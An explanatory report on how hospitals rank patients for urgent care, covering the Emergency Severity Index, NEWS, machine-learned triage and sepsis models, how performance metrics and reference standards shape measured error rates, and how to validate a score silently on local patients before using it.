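# Overseeing AI systems that rank people for scarce urgent care

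## How patients are ranked for urgent care

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse does it within minutes of a patient's arrival, usually on a five-level scale. Hospitals continue to rank patients after admission. Ward staff regularly measure vital signs such as pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and an early-warning score combines the readings into one number that estimates the risk of serious deterioration, such as death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Both kinds of ranking began as rules that a nurse could apply with a chart and a pen. Many hospitals now also use computer models that derive their rules from the records of past patients.

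A 57-year-old walks into a crowded emergency department after several days of coughing and a fever the night before. The patient's temperature is now 38.5°C, with a pulse of 100 beats a minute and a breathing rate of 26 breaths a minute. Oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, is 90%. The case comes from the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for the triage scale that 94% of US emergency departments use. A nurse has to decide whether the patient goes straight to a treatment room or waits. If the doctors then admit the patient, the second kind of ranking begins, and staff will score much the same vital signs repeatedly until discharge.

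### Why a rank is relative

Ranking matters because staff, rooms and beds are limited. In the emergency department, the scarce resources are examination rooms and the time of nurses and doctors. On the wards, they are intensive-care beds and the rapid-response team, a small group of clinicians who come to the bedside when a patient gets worse. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) puts US emergency visits at more than 145 million a year, with demand far above supply.

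Suppose ten people are waiting, a room comes free every 20 minutes, and the nurse moves a coughing patient from tenth place to second. That patient gets a room 160 minutes sooner, and eight others each wait 20 minutes longer, which also adds up to 160 minutes. The move adds no capacity, so it helps only if those eight can wait more safely than the patient who passed them. Over-triage, which means giving patients a more urgent rank than their condition calls for, therefore harms other patients, even though each promotion looks cautious on its own.

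A patient's triage level should reflect their current risk, however crowded the department is. Colleagues sometimes press triage nurses to downgrade a patient because the department is full, a practice that the Emergency Nurses Association calls dangerous but not uncommon. The association also acknowledges that some patients at level 2, the second most urgent, will have to wait, though they should not. A patient's level therefore does not fix their place in line. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales tie each level to a time within which a doctor should see the patient, but the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sets no such times. A patient at ESI level 2 may get a room at once on a quiet morning but wait behind six other level 2 patients on a winter evening.

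Competition for urgent care is harder to see on hospital wards because patients don't wait in a line. But a rapid-response team can be at only one bedside at a time, and an intensive-care bed holds only one patient.

### The Emergency Severity Index

The ESI runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The nurse works through four questions in order.

**A. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now?** If so, the patient is level 1. Examples are a breathing tube, a shock to the heart or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Tests do not count, even an urgent brain scan for a stroke. The coughing patient needs no such intervention but is close to level 1. The handbook's examples of level 1 include an oxygen saturation below 90%, if that is abnormal for the person and accompanied by other signs of respiratory trouble.

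**B. Is this a high-risk situation?** The nurse asks whether the patient could easily deteriorate, has become newly confused or drowsy, or is in severe pain or distress. If any of these is true, the patient is level 2. Chest pain that suggests a heart attack qualifies, as does a fever in someone on chemotherapy. The nurse can't tell at first sight whether a cough with fever is pneumonia or an ordinary virus, so they go on to the next question.

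**C. How many kinds of resource will the patient need?** Blood and urine tests together count as one resource, X-rays as another, and intravenous fluids as a third. Physical examinations, tablets and crutches don't count as resources. Patients who need no resources are assigned level 5, those who need one are assigned level 4, and those who need two or more are assigned level 3. Blood tests and a chest X-ray would put the coughing patient at level 3.

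**D. Are the vital signs high-risk?** An adult's vital signs are high-risk if the pulse is above 100, the breathing rate is above 20 or the oxygen saturation is below 92%. The coughing patient breathes 26 times a minute and has a saturation of 90%, so the nurse moves the patient up to level 2.

Unlike the other questions, question C is used to forecast workload. The nurse reaches it only after judging the patient stable, and uses the answer to help decide which part of the department the patient should go to. Question D is meant to identify patients whom the nurse wrongly judged stable.

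A reading outside the limits prompts the nurse to reconsider the patient's level but does not change it automatically. In one handbook example, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain, a pulse of 102 and otherwise normal readings stays at level 3. In another, a 72-year-old with advanced lung disease is breathing fast and has an oxygen saturation of 91%, which is usual for her. The correct level is 2, in case she has sepsis (life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection), because she has an infected cat bite and her inhaled steroids may mute her body's response to infection. A nurse might well miss this by attributing her fast breathing to her lung disease.

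A scale that depends this much on judgement gives uneven results, and it puts many patients in the middle level. Nurses at 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, put 61.4% of 5.3 million adult visits at level 3, according to *Mistriaged* (Lesnick, 2023), a summary of a study that also judged about a third of all the visits mistriaged. The scale doesn't help staff decide which level 3 patients to see first.

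### The National Early Warning Score

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) leaves much less to the judgment of the person doing the scoring. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for British hospital doctors, published it in 2012 and revised it in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Staff take six measurements and give each one 0 to 3 points, with more points the further it is from normal. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, so the total ranges from 0 to 20.

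The coughing patient can go through the same procedure. The handbook doesn't give this patient's blood pressure or level of alertness, so the table assumes that both are normal and that the patient is breathing ordinary air.

| Measurement | Patient | Range that scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 26 | 12–20 | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 90% | 96% or more | 3 |
| Extra oxygen | No (assumed) | No | 0 |
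| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Normal (assumed) | 111–219 | 0 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 100 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert (assumed) | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.5°C | 36.1–38.0°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **8** |

If either assumption about blood pressure or alertness is wrong, the total can only go up. It would fall to 5 if a clinician decided to use NEWS's second oxygen scale, on which a saturation of 90% scores 0. That scale is for patients who retain carbon dioxide, most often people with chronic lung disease, for whom doctors aim at a saturation of 88–92%.

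Different staff assess a patient who scores 8 than one who scores 5. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a chart that accompanies the score, links each total to a response. At 0, staff repeat the measurements at least every 12 hours, and at 1 to 4, at least every four to six hours. At 5 or more, they repeat them at least every hour, and a clinician or team competent in acute illness urgently assesses the patient. At 7 or more, staff monitor the patient continuously, and a team with critical-care skills, including someone who can manage an airway, carries out an emergency assessment and considers a move to a higher-dependency or intensive-care unit. A single measurement that scores 3 also prompts a medical review, whatever the total.

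The committee that built NEWS set its points by reviewing those in earlier scores and adjusting them by clinical opinion. It then chose alert thresholds of 5 and 7 based on how often each total would raise an alert and how well the score predicted death in hospital. The Royal College of Physicians wrote that a score that was too sensitive "would have overwhelmed hospitals", while with one that raised alerts too rarely, staff would have missed the chance to step in early. The college presents NEWS as an aid to clinical judgement and expects that staff will sometimes be more worried about a patient than the total suggests.

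### What machine-learned tools add

In machine learning, a program works out the weights from the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. It can also use far more information than a nurse could add up at a bedside.

Levin and colleagues, whose lead author works for the diagnostics company Danaher, describe a triage tool that uses information the nurse already records: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From this it estimates the probabilities of critical care, emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next, and admission to hospital. The developers define critical care as admission to intensive care or death in hospital.

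The tool then uses cut-offs to turn the probabilities into a recommended level from 1 to 5. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. As a hypothetical example, a hospital might set the cut-off for level 2 at a 5% risk of critical care. A patient with a 6% risk would then get level 2, despite a 94% chance of not needing critical care. For a patient with a 1% risk, the tool would look at the probability of admission and recommend level 3 if admission was likely or level 5 if it was unlikely.

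The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short, plain-language explanation of what drove it for that patient. The nurse can accept it or assign another level. The two levels can differ without either being wrong, because they are based on different criteria. Under the ESI, a nurse assigns level 3 to a patient expected to need two or more kinds of resource, while the tool bases level 3 on the chance of admission. The tool's practical appeal is that it could ease crowding at level 3, which *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of uses in hospitals, associates with prolonged waiting. In three emergency departments that adopted the tool, the share of patients at that level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%.

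The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model gives every patient in the emergency department or in a hospital bed a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. That is 96 scores a day, even for a patient with a NEWS of 0, whose vital signs a nurse might take twice a day. When a score reaches the threshold the hospital has chosen, clinical staff receive an alert. The model comes from Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

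The triage tool gives its assessment once, to a nurse who is already looking at the patient, while the sepsis model scores patients repeatedly and its alerts interrupt staff who are busy with someone else. Repeated scoring can pick up a patient who was well at noon and is ill by four, but each new score is another chance for a false alarm.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can suggest a triage level from a written description of the patient. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support for triage*, researchers asked these models for an ESI level, giving them either only the symptoms a member of the public might type in or those symptoms plus the first clinical measurements.

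### What the performance figures mean

Developers and hospitals describe all these systems with the same few measures, most of which can be defined using one table. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 30 are seriously ill. The system flags patients whose scores are at or above its threshold.

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 873 | 885 |
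| **Total** | **30** | **970** | **1,000** |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the system flags, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it does not flag, here 873 of 970, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 18 of 115, or about 16%. The number needed to evaluate is how many flagged patients staff must check, on average, to find one who is ill. It equals 1 divided by the PPV, or 6.4 in this table. Accuracy is not useful for outcomes this rare, because a system that flagged nobody would be correct for 97% of patients but miss all 30 who were ill.

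The proportion of ill patients in the table is realistic. Wong and colleagues found sepsis in 3.3% of 227,091 hospital encounters. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) reports that 4.0% of 33,472 ward stays at a Michigan hospital included a death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or start of mechanical ventilation.

Unlike sensitivity, specificity and PPV, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who is not ill, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 30 ill patients and 970 others, there are 29,100 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.86 means that the ill patient has the higher score in about 25,000 of them.

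That is a good result for ordering patients, but it comes from comparing each ill patient with one other patient at a time, while the hospital has 32 others for every ill patient. If a tenth of those 970 others score above the threshold, the system makes 97 false flags, about three times the number of ill patients. For half of the flags to be right at the same 60% sensitivity, the system could wrongly flag no more than 18 of the 970, a specificity of about 98%. The PPV would also rise if the illness were more common. With 300 ill patients in the 1,000 and the same 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the system would flag 180 patients rightly and 70 wrongly, giving a PPV of 72% with no change to the score.

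Real results look much like the table. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the newer Epic model over 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. Judged once per hospitalization, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Its PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the one with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92 and the PPV was 20%, while at Oregon Health & Science University they were 0.85 and 26%, both at 60% sensitivity. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

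In a systematic review of AI-assisted triage, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of adults and found an AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. They warn that such a figure does not establish that a tool does better than ordinary triage at the thresholds clinicians would use, or that patients fare better.

They also found that calibration was poorly reported. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them should turn out to be ill, and the predicted risks over the whole table should add up to about 30. The AUROC does not measure calibration. If a faulty model doubled everyone's risk, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. In the triage tool, though, a patient whose true risk was 3% would be given a risk of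 6% and cross the imaginary 5% line into level 2, as would many others.

Some scores are not probabilities. A NEWS of 8, for example, does not mean an 8% risk. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100, like a percentage, but Tuttle and colleagues point out that it is not an absolute probability either. The model caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

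## Deciding what counts as a ranking error

In the table of 1,000 patients, we assumed we knew which 30 were seriously ill. In a real hospital, reviewers have to work that out afterwards from the records, and decide in the same way whether a patient at level 3 belonged at level 2. The rule they apply is the reference standard. Until they pick one, they can't count errors or calculate sensitivity, PPV or AUROC.

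There is no generally accepted standard for urgency. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a systematic review, covered 89 evaluations of 33 triage systems. Researchers used hospital admission as a standard in 47 studies, length of stay in the emergency department in 27, resource use in 14, admission to intensive care in 13, death in the department in 12 and expert opinion in 9. Most studies used more than one. Definitions of resource use and expert opinion varied so much that the reviewers could not compare the results.

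How a ranking error is defined can change the error rate several times over. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates for AI tools ranging from 2% in one study to 17.2% in another. The reviewers suggest that the 2% may be so low because that study counted only under-triage that could do harm.

### Four candidate standards

The easiest standard to obtain is the level that the nurse recorded, because nearly every emergency visit has one. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, a test of a language model, used 11 years of children's visits with a documented ESI level at two Californian hospitals. But the recorded level can't show whether a system does better than the nurse, because every disagreement counts as the system's error, even when the system picks out a sick patient whom the nurse missed.

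The choice of standard can reverse a comparison between nurses and a model. The review *Applications of natural language processing at emergency department triage* describes an experiment in which three experts agreed unanimously on an ESI level for each of 729 records. Measured against the experts' levels, the nurses' original levels had an AUROC of 0.75 and a computer model's had 0.85. If the researchers had used the nurses' levels as the standard, the nurses would have scored a perfect 1 and the model would have looked worse.

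Expert review is the closest match to triage, because both are judgements about what a patient needs. It is slow, though, and experts who know how a case ended find it hard to ignore the outcome. At the Iranian hospital in *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*, the treating doctor entered a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing what had happened since triage. Level 2 looks like the obvious choice for a headache once the doctor knows it was a brain haemorrhage. Experts also disagree. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* reports that intensive-care specialists varied widely in their diagnoses of the same five written cases.

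Counting the resources a patient used is a natural way to check the nurse's forecast at ESI levels 3 to 5, but it measures workload rather than urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need only one injection and observation, while a stable patient with stomach ache may get blood tests, a scan and fluids. Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* counted medication, laboratory tests and X-rays, whereas an earlier study of the Canadian scale counted CT scans and specialist consultations. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about how well the scale predicts resource use.

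Later outcomes, such as intensive care or death, are harder to dispute, but they are rare. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* reports that deaths among children in emergency departments are too few to use, and that other harm is hard to trace to a longer or shorter wait. A patient's condition can also change after triage, and good care can prevent the outcome that would have shown the patient was urgent. If the patient with the allergic reaction gets adrenaline at once and goes home well that evening, the nurse who rushed them through would appear, judged by outcomes alone, to have made a mistake.

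Each of these measures fails in some cases, so some researchers combine them. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* covered almost 300,000 visits and used a three-category standard. An expert panel built the standard from several items, reasoning that no single item separates urgent patients from the rest. The researchers still describe it as a proxy.

### How often nurses mistriage

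In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) built a standard that a computer can apply to millions of records. This is the Kaiser Permanente study in which nurses put most adults at level 3. The standard combines the ESI's own count of resources with lists of drugs, procedures and transfers that indicate how ill a patient had been. Five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses agreed on the lists.

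Their most serious category is a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival, which includes a ventilator, a transfusion, or a move to intensive care or an operating room. The next category includes lifesaving interventions after the first hour, breathing support through a mask, and a second list of drugs. "Critical intervention" in the table means anything in either category.

| Level the nurse gave | Under-triaged if the patient | Over-triaged if the patient |
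|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | used fewer than two kinds of resource and had no critical intervention |
| 2 | had a lifesaving intervention within an hour | used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | had a critical intervention | used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | used two or more kinds of resource, had any listed intervention or went into hospital | used no resources |
| 5 | used any resource, had any listed intervention or went into hospital | (not possible) |

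These rules don't reproduce the ESI exactly. For example, the nurse moved the coughing patient up to level 2 because of the vital signs. If the doctor orders blood tests and a chest X-ray and nothing critical follows, either level 2 or level 3 counts as correct. If the doctor orders only the X-ray, the patient counts as over-triaged at either level, even though the nurse followed the handbook.

Sax and colleagues applied the rules to 5,315,176 adult visits at 21 emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. By this standard, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, under-triaging 3.3% and over-triaging 28.9%. Nurses had put 65.9% of the patients who later had a critical intervention at level 1 or 2. The rest included people with septic shock who needed a ventilator and had started at level 3.

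Many of the errors are mild. Sax and colleagues separately counted the errors they call meaningful. Meaningful under-triage was mostly assigning level 3 or 4 to patients who needed a critical intervention, and meaningful over-triage was assigning level 2 or 3 to patients who went home without using any resources. By this count, nurses under-triaged 1.1% of visits and over-triaged 7.0%. They were therefore wrong about a twelfth of the time, compared with a third when mild errors are included.

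When the eight clinicians reviewed 200 charts without knowing the computer's verdicts, they agreed with 96% of them. The disagreements mostly involved things that are hard to find in structured records, such as pain, long consultations and social problems. The rules also treat a patient's later needs as if the nurse could have known them. Concentrated sugar solution, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, accounted for about half of the cases in which a drug from the second list made a level 3 patient count as under-triaged. If a diabetic patient's blood sugar fell during a long wait, that could count as the nurse's error.

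Over-triage labels are less reliable than under-triage labels. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied the rules to 5,929 patients with bleeding around the brain, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. Two of the researchers read 50 charts and agreed with more than 95% of the "correct" and "under-triaged" labels but fewer than half of the "over-triaged" ones. Ambulance crews had already diagnosed some patients' heart attacks, and nurses had rightly given those patients level 1. The patients then moved through the department quickly without a critical intervention there, so the rules labeled them over-triaged.

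That fault can explain little of the 28.9%, because nurses gave level 1 to only 0.6% of adults. Nearly all the over-triage comes from patients at levels 2 to 4 who used few resources. But emergency doctors vary about twofold in the resources they use, according to research that the 2023 paper cites, so some of these patients may count as over-triaged only because their doctor used fewer resources than another would have.

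The under-triage label is more reliable, and it is associated with delay. After adjusting for differences between patients, Sax and colleagues found that doctors ordered a chest scan for a torn aorta after 46.1 minutes if the patient was under-triaged and 37.2 minutes if not. For heart attacks the difference was under a minute, probably because nurses in these departments quickly record the heart's electrical activity in such patients whatever their triage level.

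Nurses make more triage errors with children by this kind of standard. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covers 1,016,816 visits at the same number of Kaiser Permanente departments over the same years. Nurses triaged 34.1% of the children correctly, over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%.

Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found almost the same split for 74,564 visits by children with mental or behavioural symptoms: 34.4% correct, 57.1% over-triaged and 8.5% under-triaged. This does not confirm the earlier result, because they used a different standard, which draws on vital signs, pain and alertness as well as treatment. The ESI handbook tells nurses to put a child who is a danger to themselves or others at level 2, but the dataset had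 no information about such danger. A suicidal teenager with normal vital signs, little pain and no need for emergency drugs therefore counted as over-triaged if the nurse followed the handbook and assigned level 2.

Even with these faults, the Kaiser Permanente rates are the human baseline for an AI ranking. By this standard, nurses misplace a third of adults and two-thirds of children, so a tool could improve on them without being close to perfect. But it must be judged by the same standard on the same patients. Earlier studies of the ESI found mistriage rates between 12% and 45%, depending on the definition, so a vendor who reports 20% under some other definition has not shown an improvement. Each hospital also needs its own baseline, because under-triage varied threefold among the 21 departments and differed between groups of patients. The nurses were also using version 4 of the ESI, which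 the Emergency Nurses Association has since replaced, so the published rates may not match a hospital's current ones.

The baseline has to report over-triage and under-triage separately. Over-triage of adults is nearly nine times as common as under-triage, so a tool that removed 10 percentage points of over-triage would cut the total error rate from 32.2% to 25.5% even if it doubled under-triage to 6.6%. Dana Sax, who led the study, would presumably not call that progress, since in Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, Sax describes overestimating how ill a patient is as the better way to err.

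### One sepsis model, three definitions

People disagree about who has sepsis as well as how urgent it is. Researchers identify cases from combinations of test results and treatment orders in patient records, and several official definitions exist. Evaluations of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model produced AUROCs ranging from 0.63 to 0.83, but they used different definitions and took place at different hospitals, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the definition.

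Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The scores came from running the second version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, without showing clinicians the results. The three definitions were Sepsis-3, which researchers mostly use and on which the team had trained the model; SEP-1, the basis for US hospitals' quality reports; and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), a public-health definition for tracking how common sepsis is.

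| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) summarises PPV, or precision, across all thresholds. The last two columns use thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. Lead time is the time between an alert and the event it warns of, here the official start of sepsis.

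The model has its highest AUROC under SEP-1 but its highest precision (PPV) under Sepsis-3, largely because the definitions include different numbers of patients. More than twice as many visits met Sepsis-3 as SEP-1, which raises the PPV. A model that guessed at random would have an AUPRC equal to the share of visits with sepsis. The model's AUPRC is about 13 times that baseline under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under ASE, which ranks the definitions in the same order as AUROC does.

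None of the three definitions is simply wrong. The signs of infection in Sepsis-3 pick up more true cases than those in ASE, but also more patients who have no infection. ASE excludes many of these patients by requiring sustained antibiotic treatment. But depending on the definition, a salesperson could quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same scores, and both would be accurate.

The definitions also differ on when sepsis begins, and the official onset may be later than the time that matters for treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written accounts of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would treat. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% confidence interval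 5.3 to 8.8). An alert three hours before that onset would look early in a validation study, but it would come four hours after the average clinician in the survey would have started antibiotics.

The gap on a real ward may be shorter than seven hours. The clinicians read about one patient at a time, and all eight patients had sepsis, so the survey didn't measure how many patients without sepsis they would have treated. But even the low end of the interval is longer than any median lead time in the table.

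### Patients whose illness nobody treated

A worse problem is that labels based on what staff did can leave out the patients staff missed. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* explains that, under the usual Sepsis-3 rule, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a blood culture and gave antibiotics within a set time of each other. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a study of a model called COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments, uses a label that requires a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may have had neither the culture nor the antibiotics. That patient would be labelled as not having sepsis, and a low score for them would count as correct.

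In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) write the label in the data as ỹ = y × t, where y is 1 if the patient is truly ill and t is 1 if staff tested them. An ill patient whom nobody tested gets 1 × 0 = 0, the same label as a healthy patient.

Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and staff test and treat 80 of them. The system flags 60 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20. Based on the records, which show only the 80 treated cases, its sensitivity is 75% (60 of 80), but its true sensitivity is 65% (65 of 100). The 5 flags on untreated patients were perhaps the most useful, yet they are counted as false alarms. The records overstate the system's sensitivity when it misses the same patients as staff do, which is likely if it learned from records of whom they treated.

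Leaving out untested patients doesn't solve this, because it discards much of the data and the results may not apply to the patients left out. Chang and Wiens instead estimate how likely each untested patient was to be ill, accounting for how likely staff were to test similar patients. In simulations and a sepsis task with real clinical data, their method narrowed the gaps in performance between groups without making the overall ranking worse. But it can't learn about a kind of patient whom staff never test.

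The Kaiser Permanente rules have the same gap. A level 4 patient who goes home after a single X-ray counts as correctly triaged, even if everyone missed a heart attack. Sax and colleagues also excluded visits by patients who left before a clinician saw them, though some may have left because a nurse had ranked them too low.

### How to choose a standard

A hospital can avoid most of these traps if it settles the standard before looking at the system's results.

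1. Write down the decision that the rank will change. If the system helps decide who gets the next room, the error to look for is a patient who needed treatment within minutes and waited, and the number of resources is a poor guide to that. For a sepsis alert, the useful time is when a clinician who knew the facts would have started treatment.

2. Ask doctors and nurses to agree on signs of that error that they can find in the records, as the Kaiser Permanente panel did. *Validating obstetric triage systems, what are we really measuring* notes that researchers pick stand-in outcomes either by expert consensus or for convenience. Hospital admission is probably so popular because it is convenient.

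3. Compare the resulting labels with charts, separately for patients labelled correct, under-triaged and over-triaged, since good overall agreement can hide one label that is wrong half the time. Two clinicians should read each chart independently, first with only what the triage nurse knew and then with the rest.

4. Have physicians review a random sample of the patients whom the system ranked low, whether or not anyone tested or treated them. The sample should include people who left without being seen, and the physicians should look for return visits and deaths in the following days. If they read 300 charts and find no patient whom the system ranked too low, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. In a hospital with 20,000 low-ranked visits a year, that still leaves room for almost 200 such patients. Reviewers should repeat the exercise once the system is live,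 because its alerts will change whom staff test.

5. Judge the nurses and the system on the same visits, count under-triage and over-triage separately, and then repeat the comparison under a second reasonable definition. If the system beats the nurses under one definition and loses under the other, the hospital should go by whichever is closer to the decision it wrote down at the start.

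## Testing a score on local patients before it is used

Once a hospital has defined a ranking error, it can measure how often a score makes one. It can't get this rate from the vendor's figures, which come from other hospitals' patients. Local validation tests the score on the hospital's own patients before anyone acts on it. The usual method is silent running, in which the software scores current patients and stores the results where clinicians can't see them. If the score does badly, the hospital has lost a few months, but nobody has treated a patient wrongly because of it. Even so, Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without doing their own validation.

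### Running a score silently

The comparison of three sepsis definitions at Mass General Brigham came from a silent test whose method is a good example for other hospitals. Dutta and colleagues first matched each input that the second Epic Sepsis Model expects to its local equivalent, and trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from January to May 2023. They then froze its version, training settings and calibration, and from March to August 2024 the model scored every adult in the system's nine hospitals.

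Freezing the model during the test matters because the results apply only to the version tested. If the vendor ships an update in the third month, the hospital will have an incomplete test of each version. The gap between the training and test periods also matters, because a model will look better than it is on patients whose outcomes it has already learned from.

Replaying old records through the model is quicker than silent running and is a reasonable first check, but it uses the final version of each record. If a nurse takes a pulse at 2 p.m. and types it in at 3, a replay may give the model that reading an hour earlier than it would have been available on the ward. Silent running uses the data as they arrive, so the test includes late entries and broken connections.

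Testing the score with its alerts switched on can cause some false alarms to be recorded as correct predictions. A sepsis alert prompts staff to take cultures and give antibiotics, and these actions count as signs of infection under Sepsis-3.

The hospital should fix the outcome and the thresholds before it looks at any results. An Epic score can take about a hundred values, and there are three definitions of sepsis to choose from, so somebody who chooses afterwards will find a combination that makes the score look good. Dutta and colleagues decided beforehand to pick one threshold with at least 80% sensitivity, one with at least 15% PPV, and one that best balanced sensitivity against specificity. They also read 35 randomly chosen records to check that their database queries worked. That is a weak check, because even with an error rate of about 8%, 35 records could contain no errors.

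They calculated the sample size in advance as well. The number that matters most is the number of ill patients, because sensitivity depends only on them. The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity p measured on n ill patients is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis. If 3.3% of encounters involve sepsis, that takes about 11,200 encounters, or under seven months at a hospital with 20,000 a year. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients. In Wong and colleagues' study, the analysis of the Michigan hospital included 1,345 sepsis cases and gave a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 57% to 62%. A hospital that wants separate figures for the emergency department and the wards needs enough patients with sepsis in each.

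The plan should also name the score the new one has to beat and the result that would stop the project. The history of the Epic Sepsis Model shows the risk of leaving these steps until after a tool is in use.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression, which adds up a patient's data using a fixed set of weights. Every hospital got the same weights, which Epic had derived from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

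The University of Michigan's health system had a licence for Epic's sepsis prediction model and asked Karandeep Singh, a professor there, to chair a committee overseeing its uses of machine learning. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but no independent group had checked this, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and published the results in 2021.

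Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan it was 0.63. With the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis at any later point in their stay, so staff would have had to assess about eight to find one. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments to find each case.

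MedCity News (2021) misread the AUROC when it reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. An AUROC of 0.63 means that if one patient with sepsis and one without are picked at random, the model has about a 63% chance of scoring the patient with sepsis higher. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of patients correctly, which is fewer than if it had flagged nobody.

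Epic disputed the study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes a company statement that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that "wants to cast a wide net". The company said that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. This is sound advice about false alarms, but changing the threshold wouldn't change the AUROC, and raising it above 6 could only have increased the share of sepsis patients the model missed.

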